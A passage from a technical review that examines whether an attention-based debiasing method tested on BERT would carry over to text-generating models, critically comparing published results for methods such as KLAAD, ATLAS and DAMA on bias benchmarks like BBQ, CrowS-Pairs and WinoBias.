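For race, the results depended heavily on which features were switched off. Switching off the features with the most influence on the race assigned to names reduced racial bias about professions by 34.2%, while accuracy on names fell only from 94.9% to 92.9%. Switching off the features that correlated with race in the profession task lowered accuracy on names to 81.1% and increased bias by 11%. Removing features because they are associated with a group can therefore damage useful knowledge without making the model fairer.

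Gender bias was easier to reduce without losing accuracy. Removing the features identified by attribution based on names reduced gender bias about professions by 6.1%, while accuracy on names rose from 87.3% to 88.0%. Shan and Mueller also tested the model on Winogender, a set of 720 sentences in which the model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy rose from 78.5% to 81.4% after they removed the features with the most influence on the gender assigned to professions. On the 240 sentences where the pronoun contradicts the stereotype for the profession, it rose from 69.6% to 79.6%.

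The same approach did not work for every kind of bias. When Shan and Mueller switched off the most influential features for predicting the education that a profession requires, the model answered "Bachelor's degree" for almost every profession, and its answers moved 75.5% further from official US statistics. Choosing the features by correlation instead brought the answers 30.7% closer.

The attribution method also raised the perplexity of the model's answers by about 30% on average, compared with 4% for correlation. But these figures are not a good measure of language ability. Shan and Mueller had an older model, GPT-2 Large, score short lists in a fixed format, so stray punctuation could raise the perplexity even when the answers were valid.

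Shan and Mueller's results suggest that debiasing need not harm a model's ability to resolve pronouns, but they selected which features to remove, whereas Lu and colleagues' method folds every coordinate in the changed layer. Training can adjust the layer to suit the task, but training a classifier for hateful posts does little to reward keeping track of pronouns.

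## Why might results from BERT not carry over to models that generate text?

Kim and colleagues' second objection is that Lu and colleagues evaluated their method only on BERT, which "raises concerns about its effectiveness in generative language modeling contexts". In fact, Lu and colleagues also tested vision transformers and got their largest improvement with one of them. But all of the models were classifiers, and none of the tests required predicting a word, even a masked one.

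A test of AttenD, the earlier method that equalises BERT's attention to group words, suggests that reducing bias this way can damage a model's ability to predict words. In *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025) used AttenD to retrain BERT Base on short sentences about professions. They measured bias as the distance between the model's split of male and female words for each profession and an even split. Bias fell by 99.7%, but the loss on masked words in ordinary text rose from 0.474 to 10.8, which is worse than the loss of about 10.3 from guessing uniformly among BERT's roughly 30,000 tokens. A model that can no longer predict words also gives "he" and "she" similar probabilities, so the lower bias score is little evidence that AttenD works.

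Gaci and colleagues' own version of AttenD lost only 1.4 points on StereoSet's language-modelling score, so the narrow training sentences may have caused the collapse. Classification tests can easily miss such damage because developers retrain the model for each task.

### What the two kinds of model share

*ENTP* (2024), a study of BERT-style networks as text generators, points out that BERT and a generative model compute attention with the same dot product and softmax, apart from the causal mask. Lu and colleagues' formula does not require a model to use the words both before and after a given word.

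Lu and colleagues' method is easier to transfer to text generators than some others. Kim and colleagues explain why two debiasing methods for BERT do not suit generators. FairFil filters a vector for the whole sentence that draws on context from both directions, and Auto-Debias relies on fill-in-the-blank prompts. Lu and colleagues' method needs neither, and a developer could add it to the last layer of Llama with a few lines of code.

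The results seem most likely to carry over when a generative model is used as a classifier. The last token of a text can attend to all the others, so its query can replace BERT's CLS query, and the model still has one label to predict. Text generation differs from classification in at least six ways.

### One query or many

For a text of 128 tokens, only the CLS query's 128 attention weights in each head of the layer added to BERT affect the label. In a model that generates text, all 128 queries affect the output, and the causal mask leaves 8,256 weights per head.

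The variety of queries in a generative model is a bigger problem than their larger number. The CLS token has the same role in every text, so the average CLS query is a sensible reference point for aligning texts about women with texts about men. A generative model has queries for every kind of token, including names, verbs and commas. If the layer pools them all, the overall mean depends mostly on tokens that have nothing to do with social groups.

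Suppose that 95% of tokens do not refer to a person and average −2 on one query coordinate. The rest refer in equal numbers to women, with an average of 3, and men, with an average of 1. The standard deviation within each group is 1. The overall mean is −1.8 and the overall standard deviation is 1.35. After standardisation, the averages are 3.57 for women and 2.08 for men. Both are well above zero, so taking absolute values changes almost nothing and the difference of 1.49 remains.

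These numbers are invented, and real queries may behave better. Computing separate statistics for each position would not solve the problem, because the tenth token is a different word in every text. BERT already has this difficulty with its keys, but in a model that generates text it affects the queries too. A developer could compute separate statistics for words that refer to people, but would then need a way to find those words, which would make the method somewhat less simple.

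### Statistics that include later tokens

Batch normalisation of text usually computes its statistics over all the words in the batch, as Shen, Yao and colleagues (2020) explain in *PowerNorm*. Lu and colleagues do not specify whether their layer does this during training. If it does, each token's query depends slightly on later words in the same text. The causal mask does not prevent this because it acts only on the logits.

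BERT reads in both directions anyway, so leaking information from later words does no harm there. In a model that generates text, the leak reveals part of what the model is being trained to predict. According to *Attention is Just Another Name for Coupling?* (2026), this makes the training loss misleadingly low, and the model behaves differently in use, when later words do not exist yet.

*Patching Leaks in the Charformer for Efficient Character-Level Generation* (2022) measured a leak of this type in a network that averages neighbouring characters. It tested the network on sequences of random tokens, which can't be predicted, so any accuracy above chance had to come from a leak. Accuracy was far above chance at some positions. One proposed repair was to apply a causal mask when computing the averages.

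A leak through batch statistics should be much weaker, because the averages cover more tokens. Raising one later token's coordinate by 4 moves the mean by 0.001 in a batch of 4,000 tokens, compared with 0.04 in a batch containing a single 100-token text. Developers could avoid the leak by using the stored running values during training too, although this complicates calculating gradients.

A second problem is that the stored values may not match the batches the model trained on. Henry and colleagues remark that batch normalisation works badly for language. This is clearly true of translation, but the evidence for language modelling is contradictory. Shen and colleagues replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation in a small language model, and perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose from 20.9 to 27.2. *Understanding the Failure of Batch Normalization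 for Transformers in NLP* (Wang, Wu and Huang, 2022) followed similar settings and found a large improvement instead. The table gives some of its results. The mismatch is the typical difference between batch and stored statistics in the last normalisation layer, with the figures for the mean and the standard deviation added together.

| Task | Layer normalisation | Batch normalisation | Mismatch |
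|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, WMT16 (BLEU, higher is better) | 27.3 | 25.2 | 38% |
| Language modelling, WikiText-103 (perplexity, lower is better) | 24.6 | 17.8 | 5% |
| Sentiment classification, IMDB (accuracy, %) | 84.1 | 84.0 | 9% |

Wang and colleagues think the mismatch determines whether batch normalisation helps or harms. The model uses stored statistics at test time, so a leak from later words cannot explain the low perplexity. Wang and colleagues do not explain why Shen and colleagues got the opposite result on the same text collection.

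Classification accuracy hardly changed, but the results for translation and language modelling changed a lot, so a classifier seems to be a poor guide to how batch statistics affect other language tasks. However, both studies changed the normalisation of the vectors that pass between parts of the network, and neither measured the effect on queries and keys. For translation, Shen and colleagues changed the normalisation only in the half of the network that reads the source text.

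Shen and colleagues' solution was to stop subtracting the mean and to divide by a running average of the coordinates' size, which lowered perplexity to 17.9. Lu and colleagues' method could use the running average too, but it would still have to subtract the mean, because that step places the two groups on opposite sides of zero.

### Rotary position encoding

BERT adds information about a token's position to its vector before the first layer. Llama and many other generators instead use rotary position encoding, which acts inside each attention head. It divides the coordinates of every query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The dot product of a query and a key then depends on how far apart their tokens are, but not on where the tokens are in the text.

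If a developer takes absolute values after the rotation, this property is lost. Take a single pair of coordinates, a rotation of 45° per position, and a query and a key that are both (1, 0) before rotation. In both rows of the table, the tokens are two positions apart:

| Position of key | Position of query | Rotated key | Rotated query | Dot product with signs | Dot product after absolute values |
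|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | (0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 1 |

Moving both tokens one position to the right should leave the dot product unchanged, but it rises from 0 to 1. If the layer takes absolute values before the rotation, the dot product is 0 both before and after the move.

Standardisation also makes more sense before the rotation. After the rotation, the vectors point in all directions, so each coordinate's mean over many positions tends towards zero and subtracting it no longer centres the groups.

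Placing both operations first has the side effect that dot products can become negative again. In the example, two tokens four positions apart would have a dot product of −1. The limit on δ from second moments still holds, because rotating a vector does not change its length.

All of this follows from the formulas, but some measurements suggest that taking absolute values after rotation, the wrong order, would not be disastrous if the model trained that way from the start. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained small language models with different position encodings. The loss was 3.73 with rotary encoding and 3.81 without any encoding, which is about 8% higher perplexity. A model without position encoding still gets some information about token order from the causal mask. But taking absolute values after rotation both removes information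 about distance and adds fluctuations that depend on position, which the layer would have to learn to ignore.

### Attention on the first token

Language models often give a lot of attention to the first token of a text, whatever it is. Gu and colleagues counted a head as having an "attention sink" if the first token received more than 30% of its attention on average in texts of 64 tokens. By this measure, 99% of the heads in Llama 3 8B had one. Attention sinks appeared even in a model with 14 million parameters.

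In Llama 3 8B, the first token's key is shorter than other keys, but it points in nearly the same direction as most queries, so its dot products with them are large. Its value vector is also short, so the attention it receives adds little to the output. Gu and colleagues conclude that the first token stores attention that is not needed elsewhere. The softmax forces a head's attention weights to add up to 1, but the head can still keep its output small by putting most of that weight on the first token.

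Lu and colleagues' method would disturb this arrangement. The first token's logits are large because of a direction that most queries share, and subtracting the average query removes that direction. The effect depends on how the layer computes its statistics.

- If the layer pools all tokens, the first token's key may end up far from the mean, since it differs so much from the others. Suppose its standardised coordinates have a typical size of 2 and d = 64. With absolute values and random queries, its logit would average 12.8, compared with 5.1 for an ordinary token. That is enough for about 78% of the attention among 512 tokens, so the sink would return for a different reason.
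- If the layer keeps separate statistics for each position, the sink could disappear. Many models start every text with the same marker. Because of the causal mask, this marker sees only itself, so its key never changes and has a standard deviation of zero. Adding a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero would turn the key into a vector of zeros. Its logit would always be 0, and it would get less than 1% as much attention as an ordinary token.

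The second problem cannot occur in BERT because the CLS token at the start attends to the whole text, so its key varies from one text to the next.

These are calculations, but Gu and colleagues measured what happens in models without attention sinks. They trained models whose attention weights did not have to add up to 1, and no sinks formed. Without sinks, loss was 3.70 instead of 3.73 in small models and 3.10 instead of 3.07 in models with a billion parameters. A model can therefore learn to work without sinks, but removing a sink from a trained model is riskier. When they trained models with an extra learned token that served as the sink and then removed that token, performance dropped significantly.

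Another of their experiments comes closer to Lu and colleagues' use of absolute values. They trained a small model in which a function made every query and key coordinate positive before the dot product. Its loss was 4.19, compared with 3.73 for ordinary attention, which means about 58% higher perplexity. This suggests that absolute values could harm a generative model, but it is only rough evidence, because the experiment also removed the softmax's exponential and changed every layer rather than only the final one. A version that kept the signs but had no exponential and no normalisation had a loss of 3.99, so positive coordinates probably account for only part of the increase. The function also preserved the order of the coordinates, which absolute values do not.

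### One label or a whole vocabulary

The correct answers in HateXplain and MultiNLI are never words such as "he" or "she", so the layer on top of BERT could lose information about gender without necessarily making more mistakes. The last layer of a generative model has to help predict such words, along with the rest of the vocabulary.

Results from LLaMA show how hard it is to remove only the unwanted gender information. In *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023) gave the model prompts that mention a profession and are likely to continue with a pronoun. They used two ratings for each profession, one for its gender by stereotype and one for its gender by definition. "Lifeguard", for example, has a male stereotype but no gender by definition. They then used a regression to estimate how much each rating shifted the difference between the probabilities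 of "he" and "she".

Their method, DAMA, edits the feed-forward networks and leaves attention unchanged. It had these effects:

| Model | Influence of stereotype, before → after | Influence of definition, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.235 → −0.005 | 0.320 → 0.038 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.270 → 0.148 | 0.351 → 0.222 |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.249 → 0.185 | 0.316 → 0.251 |

In the 7-billion-parameter model, DAMA removed the influence of stereotypes but also most of the influence of words whose definition includes a gender. The larger models kept more of both influences. DAMA targets directions associated with stereotypes, while Lu and colleagues' method folds every coordinate in the same way, so it could also remove gender information that is part of a word's definition. A model that generates text could then call a waitress "he".

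The second part of the method, which aligns the values of examples with the same target label, is even harder to transfer. A generator's target label at each position is the next word. Aligning all contexts that continue with "the" would have no obvious benefit, and doing so for "she" would group representations by gender, the opposite of the intended effect. A developer could leave this part out, but in a single run on CelebA, omitting it raised the demographic parity gap above that of ordinary training.

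### Errors that feed into later text

A classifier makes a single decision, whereas a generator adds each word to its own input, so one biased word can influence everything after it. If a story about a nurse continues with "she", later sentences should also use "she" to stay consistent, so the debiasing has to work at the first pronoun.

Small biases also matter more when a model makes many decisions per text. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of producing a stereotyped phrase at each of 200 positions, independently. The text then has an 87% chance of containing at least one. Halving the chance at each position lowers this only to 63%, whereas halving a classifier's error rate would halve the number of texts with an error.

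As *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) explains, autoregressive models learn to predict each word from the true preceding text, but in use they predict from their own output, including any mistakes in it. This mismatch is called exposure bias. A layer that behaves well on human text during training could therefore behave differently on generated text, especially if it uses means and standard deviations stored from the training data.

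*RAE-AR* (2026) found a related problem in models that generate images piece by piece. Normalising the pieces made training easier and faster but did not guarantee better images, because errors in earlier pieces still degraded later ones. Adding random noise to the inputs during training made the models more tolerant of such errors. The parallel with Lu and colleagues' method is loose, because the study normalised the pieces themselves, not queries and keys. Still, it suggests testing a text generator with normalised queries and keys on its own text as well as on human text.

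### Where bias sits in the network

Changing the last attention layer can help only if that layer has enough influence on the bias in the output. The evidence that it does in models that generate text is mixed.

*Bias A-head?* looked for biased heads in BERT Base and the smallest GPT-2, which both have 12 layers of 12 heads. Its bias measure compares the model's vectors for stereotyped words, such as "emotional", with those for male and female words. Each head's score estimates how much the bias would fall if the head contributed slightly less. In both models, most heads scored near zero and a few scored much higher. Biased heads appeared in all layers.

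BERT and GPT-2 seem to distribute bias over their attention heads in a similar way, which is one reason to expect results to carry over. But this distribution also means that the last layer contains only some of the biased heads. That layer has 8% of all heads in these two small models and 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. GPT-2 also had more heads than BERT with clearly negative scores, which means that weakening those heads would increase bias. A method that changes every head in a layer would also change any of these heads in it.

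Labels such as "biased head" may be less reliable than they sound. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) examines a similar technique in Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Its subtitle calls the attribution of bias to heads non-identifiable, meaning that the data fit more than one explanation. In its experiments, the answers used to find biased heads depended strongly on the persona that the prompt told the model to adopt.

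Limisiewicz and colleagues traced gender bias in LLaMA in a different way:

1. They ran a prompt about a profession and stored the output of every component.
2. They ran it again with random noise added to the profession, so that the model could no longer recognise it.
3. They repeated the noisy run, each time restoring the stored output of one component at one token, and measured how much of the original preference for "he" or "she" returned.

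In the 7-billion-parameter model, which has 32 layers, the strongest effects came from feed-forward networks, in the first few layers at the profession word and in layers 18 to 25 at the last token of the prompt. The effects of attention were spread over many layers and tokens, and Limisiewicz and colleagues think they mainly reflect bias from the feed-forward networks. If so, the differences in final-layer attention that Kim and colleagues measured in another Llama model may result from bias that earlier layers had already added to the tokens' vectors. Equalising attention in the last layer would not remove that bias, because the residual connection carries those vectors past the attention step.

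The last feed-forward networks seemed to counteract the bias slightly. Changing the final attention layer would alter the input to the last of these networks, which could weaken this effect.

Editing the feed-forward networks removed only part of the bias, however. Limisiewicz and colleagues also used WinoBias, which tests whether a model can tell which of two professions a pronoun refers to. LLaMA 7B was 40.3 percentage points more accurate when the right answer matched the stereotype than when it contradicted it. DAMA reduced this difference only to 31.5 points, although it had removed almost all stereotyping in the pronoun prompts. Perplexity rose from 26.1 to 28.9. Either DAMA left some bias in the feed-forward networks or other parts of the model also contribute to it.

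Attention heads are one possible target for reducing bias. In *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, a pilot study with four language models, Jahan (2026) removed a small set of directions from the outputs of selected heads, and the WinoBias gap narrowed in all four. This result supports targeting attention, but it doesn't support Lu and colleagues' first step specifically, because that step changes how much a head attends to each token rather than editing the head's output.

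*I CAN Debias* (2026) gives another reason to look at later layers. It searched the parts of three large language models that compute queries, keys and values for neurons that counteract social bias, and found them mainly in the deeper layers. Query neurons made up 46% to 50% of those found, but this doesn't support changing queries, because the models have four times as many query neurons as key or value neurons and 67% would be expected by chance. Keys accounted for 22% to 23% and values for 29% to 32%, compared with 17% expected for each. Relative to their number, value neurons were the most likely to counteract bias and query neurons the least.

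These neurons reduce bias, so their position in the later layers does not necessarily favour a method that alters those layers. Standardisation and absolute values could weaken the neurons' effect along with any bias in the queries and keys.

### Masked and autoregressive models compared directly

Shrestha and Srinivasan measured gender bias across 225 professions in three BERT-type models and several versions of Llama and Qwen. When the target was an even split between men and women, their bias score was 0.032 to 0.096 in the BERT-type models, but only 0.0004 and 0.0008 in the two Llama models they later tried to debias. They conclude that the autoregressive models had no bias by this standard. If so, Lu and colleagues' method would have no bias to correct in those models.

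The results may differ because Shrestha and Srinivasan measured the two kinds of model differently. They used the probability of the gendered word for BERT-type models, but the loss of the whole sentence for autoregressive models. If that loss is an average over tokens, as cross-entropy normally is, averaging removes most of the difference between "he" and "she".

Suppose a model assigns "he" twice the probability of "she" in a sentence of eight tokens, and the other tokens are equally likely either way. If we compare the probabilities of the two words, the split is 67 to 33 and the bias score is 0.029. If we compare the average loss over the sentence instead, the split is 52 to 48 and the score is 0.0005, close to the figures for Llama. Average loss could therefore make a model with a strong preference look almost unbiased.

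The second target was the actual share of men and women in each profession, taken from US labour statistics. The Llama models scored 0.123 and 0.118 on this target. Their scores were high for professions dominated by one gender and about 0.001 for balanced ones. Any measure that always gives a nearly even split would produce this pattern, so the pattern doesn't settle whether the models were unbiased.

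The debiasing results are easier to compare because Shrestha and Srinivasan trained both kinds of model towards the same labour statistics with the same type of loss, which directly penalises the difference between the model's split and the target. Bias scores fell by 60% to 67% in the BERT-type models and by 54% and 57% in the two Llama models. Llama's perplexity on a separate text collection rose by 4% to 6%. The comparison is imperfect because they updated all the parameters of the BERT-type models but only small added matrices in Llama, and the two bias scores measure different things.

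This is moderately encouraging for debiasing in general, because a training signal that acts on a model's word probabilities worked on both kinds of model. Lu and colleagues' method has no such signal. To make the output fairer, it relies on changing how the last layer computes attention, so its success depends much more on the architecture and on what that layer does.

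## What have other attention-level methods achieved in models that generate text?

Several research groups have tried to make text generators less biased by changing their attention. None of them tested Lu and colleagues' method, but their results give some idea of which layers and changes matter. Most groups report less bias with little loss of language ability. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because some of the methods directly optimise the score used to evaluate them, and KLAAD made bias worse on several measures when another group tested it.

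### How KLAAD trains attention

Kim and colleagues objected that Lu and colleagues' method does arithmetic on a trained model's attention, and they wanted to avoid this. They first measured attention gaps between paired sentences in the last layer of Llama-3.2-3B. Their method, KLAAD, trains the model to make such gaps smaller. They say it doesn't modify the model's weights directly, but the training does update the model's parameters.

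The training data are 3,911 sets of three sentences from StereoSet. In about half of the sets, the sentences differ in one word, such as a man who is "dominant" (the stereotype), "sensitive" (the anti-stereotype) or "donuts" (the unrelated version, which makes no sense). In the rest, one opening sentence has three different continuations. The loss is a weighted sum of three parts:

- **Cross-entropy**, averaged over the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, which keeps the model able to predict text.
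- **KL divergence**, Σ p log(p/q), where p is the last layer's attention in the anti-stereotyped sentence and q is its attention in the stereotyped one. It is zero when the two are identical.
- **Triplet loss**, max(0, a − b + margin), where a is the squared distance between the model's final vectors for the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, and b is the squared distance between those for the stereotyped and unrelated ones. It drops to zero once the unrelated sentence is further away by at least the margin.

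For Llama, the weights of the three parts were 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15.

The KL part may have had less influence than its weight suggests. Many attention weights are close to zero, which can make the KL divergence extremely large, so Kim and colleagues put the weights through a second softmax before comparing them. This makes any two sets of weights much more alike. In the earlier example, it reduces the KL divergence between the attention of "engines" in "She repairs engines" and in "He repairs engines" from 0.077 to 0.006. If all of a token's attention weights differed by 0.002, about the average gap Kim and colleagues measured around bias-sensitive tokens, the KL divergence after the second softmax would be about 0.000002, while a language model's cross-entropy is usually above 1. The gaps may be larger at a few positions, but this is still a very weak training signal.

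The sets with different continuations cause another problem, because matching attention position by position can compare attention to unrelated words. For example, one pair continues "She married a physicist" with "He is smart in science" in one text and "His only interest is gambling" in the other.

Kim and colleagues show heat maps of four sentence pairs in which the attention gaps shrank after training. They did not repeat the measurement on all 1,357 pairs, so it is unclear how much the gaps shrank overall.

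### KLAAD's results on three models

The table gives scores before and after KLAAD. The right answer to every ambiguous BBQ question is "unknown".

| Model | Ambiguous BBQ accuracy (%) | Answerable BBQ accuracy (%) | CrowS-Pairs (50 is ideal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.99 → 7.24 | 48.78 → 53.23 | 65.47 → 64.46 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 18.54 → 22.34 | 49.99 → 45.28 | 63.18 → 61.91 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.11 → 52.56 | 45.19 → 30.71 | 64.58 → 53.31 |

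BBQ questions have three options, so random guessing gets 33.3%. Llama's accuracy across ambiguous and answerable questions rose from 26.4% before KLAAD to 30.2% after, both below chance. The original model almost never chose "unknown". A model that always picked one of the two people at random would get 0% on ambiguous questions and 50% on answerable ones, which is close to Llama's original scores.

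The large improvement on Gemma also seems to come mainly from answering "unknown" more often. After KLAAD, Gemma got 52.6% of ambiguous questions and 30.7% of answerable ones right. A model that ignored the text, answered "unknown" half of the time and otherwise picked a person at random would get 50% and 25%. Gemma's accuracy on answerable questions fell below chance. Its overall accuracy of 41.6% was the highest in the comparison, but a model that answered "unknown" to every question would have got 50%.

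Kim and colleagues also report BBQ's bias score, which runs from −100% to +100%, with zero as the ideal. On ambiguous questions, it went from −0.06 to +0.01 for Llama, from −0.17 to −0.05 for GPT-Neo and from +0.72 to +0.27 for Gemma. If these figures are percentages, as the scale suggests, the models had hardly any bias to remove on this measure, as expected of models that choose between the two people almost at random.

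The choice of settings also helped. Kim and colleagues report results for nine combinations of loss weights and margin on each model, and they chose one for Llama mainly by its accuracy and bias scores on BBQ's ambiguous questions. In seven of the nine, Llama's bias score on those questions was further from zero than before training.

The KLAAD paper compares its method with four others that could be reproduced in generative models. Lu and colleagues' method was not among them, so the comparison cannot show whether KLAAD improves on it. On Llama, one of the four came very close to KLAAD without aligning attention. It trains the model on Wikipedia with more dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. It got 6.3% on ambiguous questions and 53.7% on answerable ones, compared with 7.2% and 53.2% for KLAAD.

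### Which parts of KLAAD matter

Kim and colleagues removed each part of the loss in turn on Llama:

| Version | Ambiguous BBQ accuracy (%) | Answerable BBQ accuracy (%) | CrowS-Pairs (50 is ideal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.99 | 48.78 | 65.47 |
| Full KLAAD | 7.24 | 53.23 | 64.46 |
| Without KL divergence | 6.22 | 53.02 | 67.74 |
| Without triplet loss | 7.85 | 52.21 | 64.56 |
| Without cross-entropy | 4.98 | 48.34 | 55.93 |

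Without the KL part, the model kept more than two thirds of the improvement on ambiguous questions and almost all of the improvement on answerable ones. Most of the gain on BBQ therefore came from ordinary training on StereoSet sentences, not from aligning attention.

The KL part made more difference on CrowS-Pairs. Training without it increased the preference for stereotyped sentences from 65.5% to 67.7%, perhaps because half the sentences the model learned to predict were stereotypes. The full method reversed this increase. The CrowS-Pairs score also fell from 67.3% to 64.9% on average as Kim and colleagues gave the KL and triplet parts more weight, but they reduced the weight of the cross-entropy at the same time. The version without cross-entropy had by far the best CrowS-Pairs score, so less training on stereotyped sentences could explain part of the trend.

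They consider CrowS-Pairs misleading for generative models because it counts which sentence a model prefers but ignores how strongly. The average gap between the two sentences' log-probabilities fell from 4.01 in the original Llama to 3.77 after KLAAD, so the preferred sentence was typically about 43 times as likely as the other, instead of 55 times. The gap narrowed in 57% of pairs and widened in 43%, so the improvement was modest.

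### Is KLAAD's text fairer or only blander?

On BOLD, which scores text that the model writes itself, KLAAD made the text more neutral for almost every group. On a sentiment scale from −1 to +1, Llama's score fell from 0.28 to 0.17 on openings about men and from 0.35 to 0.23 on openings about women. Kim and colleagues treat neutral text as less biased, but the difference between men and women narrowed only from 0.07 to 0.06.

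Other differences narrowed more. The difference in joy scores between men and women fell from 0.10 before training to 0.03 after. Across four racial groups, the difference between the highest and lowest sentiment fell from 0.13 to 0.09. But such differences would also narrow if a model wrote blander text about everyone, without describing the groups any more similarly.

Kim and colleagues say in their summary that KLAAD has minimal impact on language modelling quality, but they report no perplexity. They measure language ability by accuracy on answerable BBQ questions, which fell by 4.7 points on GPT-Neo and 14.5 on Gemma. They criticised Lu and colleagues for not adequately considering language performance, but their own evaluation has much the same gap.

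### A test of KLAAD by another group

In *MASCRDM*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) used KLAAD as a baseline on two larger models. To imitate biased training data, they trained the models on a collection of instructions and answers with all of StereoSet's stereotyped examples added. The table gives scores without and with KLAAD.

| | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous BBQ accuracy (%) | 46.17 → 45.65 | 41.54 → 33.85 |
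| Answerable BBQ accuracy (%) | 76.67 → 78.52 | 52.62 → 54.66 |
| BBQ bias score, ambiguous (0 is ideal) | 3.99 → 5.94 | 3.97 → 4.05 |
| CrowS-Pairs (50 is ideal) | 64.46 → 69.56 | 65.38 → 67.24 |

KLAAD raised accuracy on answerable questions by about two points, but both models did worse on ambiguous questions and preferred stereotyped sentences more often. Its effect on BOLD was the reverse of what Kim and colleagues found. For openings about Asian Americans, the sentiment score of Qwen's text rose from 0.26 to 0.59, whereas Kim and colleagues reported a fall from 0.33 to 0.23 for the smaller Llama.

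This does not prove that KLAAD fails in general. The training data were more biased than the data Kim and colleagues used. Zhang and colleagues were also promoting a competing system, so they had little reason to find the best settings for KLAAD. But developers often train models on imperfect data, and a method that needs careful tuning to avoid increasing bias would be risky to use.

Zhang and colleagues' own system checks a model throughout training and corrects its token vectors, attention, feed-forward networks and loss. It raised accuracy on ambiguous questions to 51.7% on Qwen and 52.0% on Llama, but improved CrowS-Pairs scores by only 1.5 and 0.5 points. Because the system corrects all of these parts together, the results give little evidence about the effect of correcting attention alone.

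### ATLAS: reducing attention to one person in the prompt

Adiga, Nushi and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Attention Speaks Volumes*, took a different approach that requires no training. Their method, ATLAS, works on prompts that mention two people and ask a question that the text does not answer. In one, a grandson and his grandfather try to book a cab with an app, and the model has to say who was uncomfortable using the phone. For each prompt, ATLAS does the following:

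1. It finds which of the two people the model is more likely to name.
2. In each layer, it averages over all heads the attention weight that the prompt's last token gives to that person, and picks the three layers with the highest averages.
3. In the first of these layers, it multiplies the last token's attention weights on that person by a factor λ. It tries up to 11 values between 1 and 0.01 and keeps the one that brings the two people's probabilities closest together. It then does the same in the other two layers.

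Lu and colleagues' method changes the inputs to the softmax, whereas ATLAS shrinks attention weights after the softmax. The weights in ATLAS then add up to less than 1, so the head passes on less information about the favoured person without necessarily giving more attention to the other person.

Adiga and colleagues score each prompt as exp(1 − b), where b is the larger probability divided by the smaller, so an even split scores 1. They then average the scores. If the model gives the grandfather 60% and the grandson 30%, b is 2 and the score is 0.37. If ATLAS changes the probabilities to 45% and 40%, the score rises to 0.88.

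Across BBQ, CrowS-Pairs and Winogender prompts, the average score rose by 0.31 for GPT-J, 0.19 for GPT-2 XL, 0.17 for Llama 2 and 0.13 for Llama 3. These figures average about 0.20, less than the 0.28 in the paper's summary.

The score was almost certain to increase, because ATLAS searches for the factor that makes the probabilities most equal on each prompt, and the score measures how equal they are. If no factor helps, λ stays at 1 and the score does not change. The results show that reducing attention to a person can make the model less likely to name them, but not that the model has become less biased more broadly.

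ATLAS does not make the model give the right answer to these questions, which is that nobody can tell. It led GPT-J to name the other person in 26% to 83% of prompts, depending on the type of bias. In their 2024 preprint, Adiga and colleagues say they did not use BBQ's bias score because it assumes an explicit "do not know" option, which free text generation lacks. Whoever uses ATLAS must also know in advance that a question is ambiguous. If the text did identify the person who struggled with the phone, the same search would pull the right and wrong answers towards equal probabilities.

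### Where ATLAS finds the bias

Adiga and colleagues conclude that bias is concentrated in later layers, typically around the last third of the network. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, attention to the favoured person was highest around layer 20. To test whether the top-ranked layers matter most, they applied the same scaling to three layers from the middle of the ranking, three from the bottom and three chosen at random. Scaling the three top-ranked layers reduced the probability ratio most for every type of bias.

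Part of this advantage comes from how the method ranks layers. A layer ranks high if it gives the favoured person a lot of attention, so scaling removes more attention there. Scaling by 0.1 removes 0.18 from a weight of 0.2 but only 0.009 from a weight of 0.01. The comparison shows where information about the person reaches the last token, which may not be where the bias arises.

Adiga and colleagues also tried picking the layers where attention to the two people differed most. This raised GPT-J's average score on BBQ from 0.37 to 0.59, but picking layers by attention to the favoured person alone raised it to 0.66. The layers with the most unequal attention were therefore not the best places to intervene.

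ATLAS seemed to leave language ability almost unaffected. GPT-J's perplexity rose by 0.34% on average (0.82% in the preprint). But Adiga and colleagues measured perplexity on the model's own answers to the test prompts, so the result shows that those answers stayed fluent but doesn't show whether the model still predicts ordinary text as well. ATLAS should not affect other text, though, because it acts only on prompts that compare two people. It also slows the model's responses, because each prompt can require up to 33 trials before the model answers.

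### Shrinking the query, key and value matrices

Hossain, Raj and colleagues (2025) came closer to Lu and colleagues' method in *Toward Inclusive Language Models* because they changed queries and keys as well as values. They weakened selected heads in five generative models, then briefly trained the models on about 1,000 unbiased examples.

To choose the heads, they first measured how much the context of a BBQ question affects the model's answer. Their score is

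Σ P(option | context and question) × log [P(option | context and question) / P(option | question)]

summed over the three options. This is the KL divergence between the model's answers with and without the context. It measures how much the context changes the answer, but not whether the change is biased. Suppose that the model gives each option a probability of 1/3 without the context. If the context raises "my daughter" to 0.6 and lowers the others to 0.2, the score is 0.15. If it raises "unknown" to 0.6 instead, which would be the right answer, the score is also 0.15.

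They then looked for heads whose largest attention weight correlated with this score across many questions. The two highest correlations were 0.72 and 0.68. The published formula takes the largest weight anywhere in a head's attention matrix, but with a causal mask that weight is always 1, because the first token can attend only to itself. A constant cannot correlate with anything, so they must have calculated something different from the published formula.

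Finally, they multiplied the query, key and value matrices of the selected heads by a factor below 1. The published factors range from 0.3 to 0.5 for the heads with the strongest correlations and from 0.7 to 0.9 for those with the weakest. The formula and the table of factors contradict each other, but these ranges fit the statement that heads with stronger correlations are weakened more.

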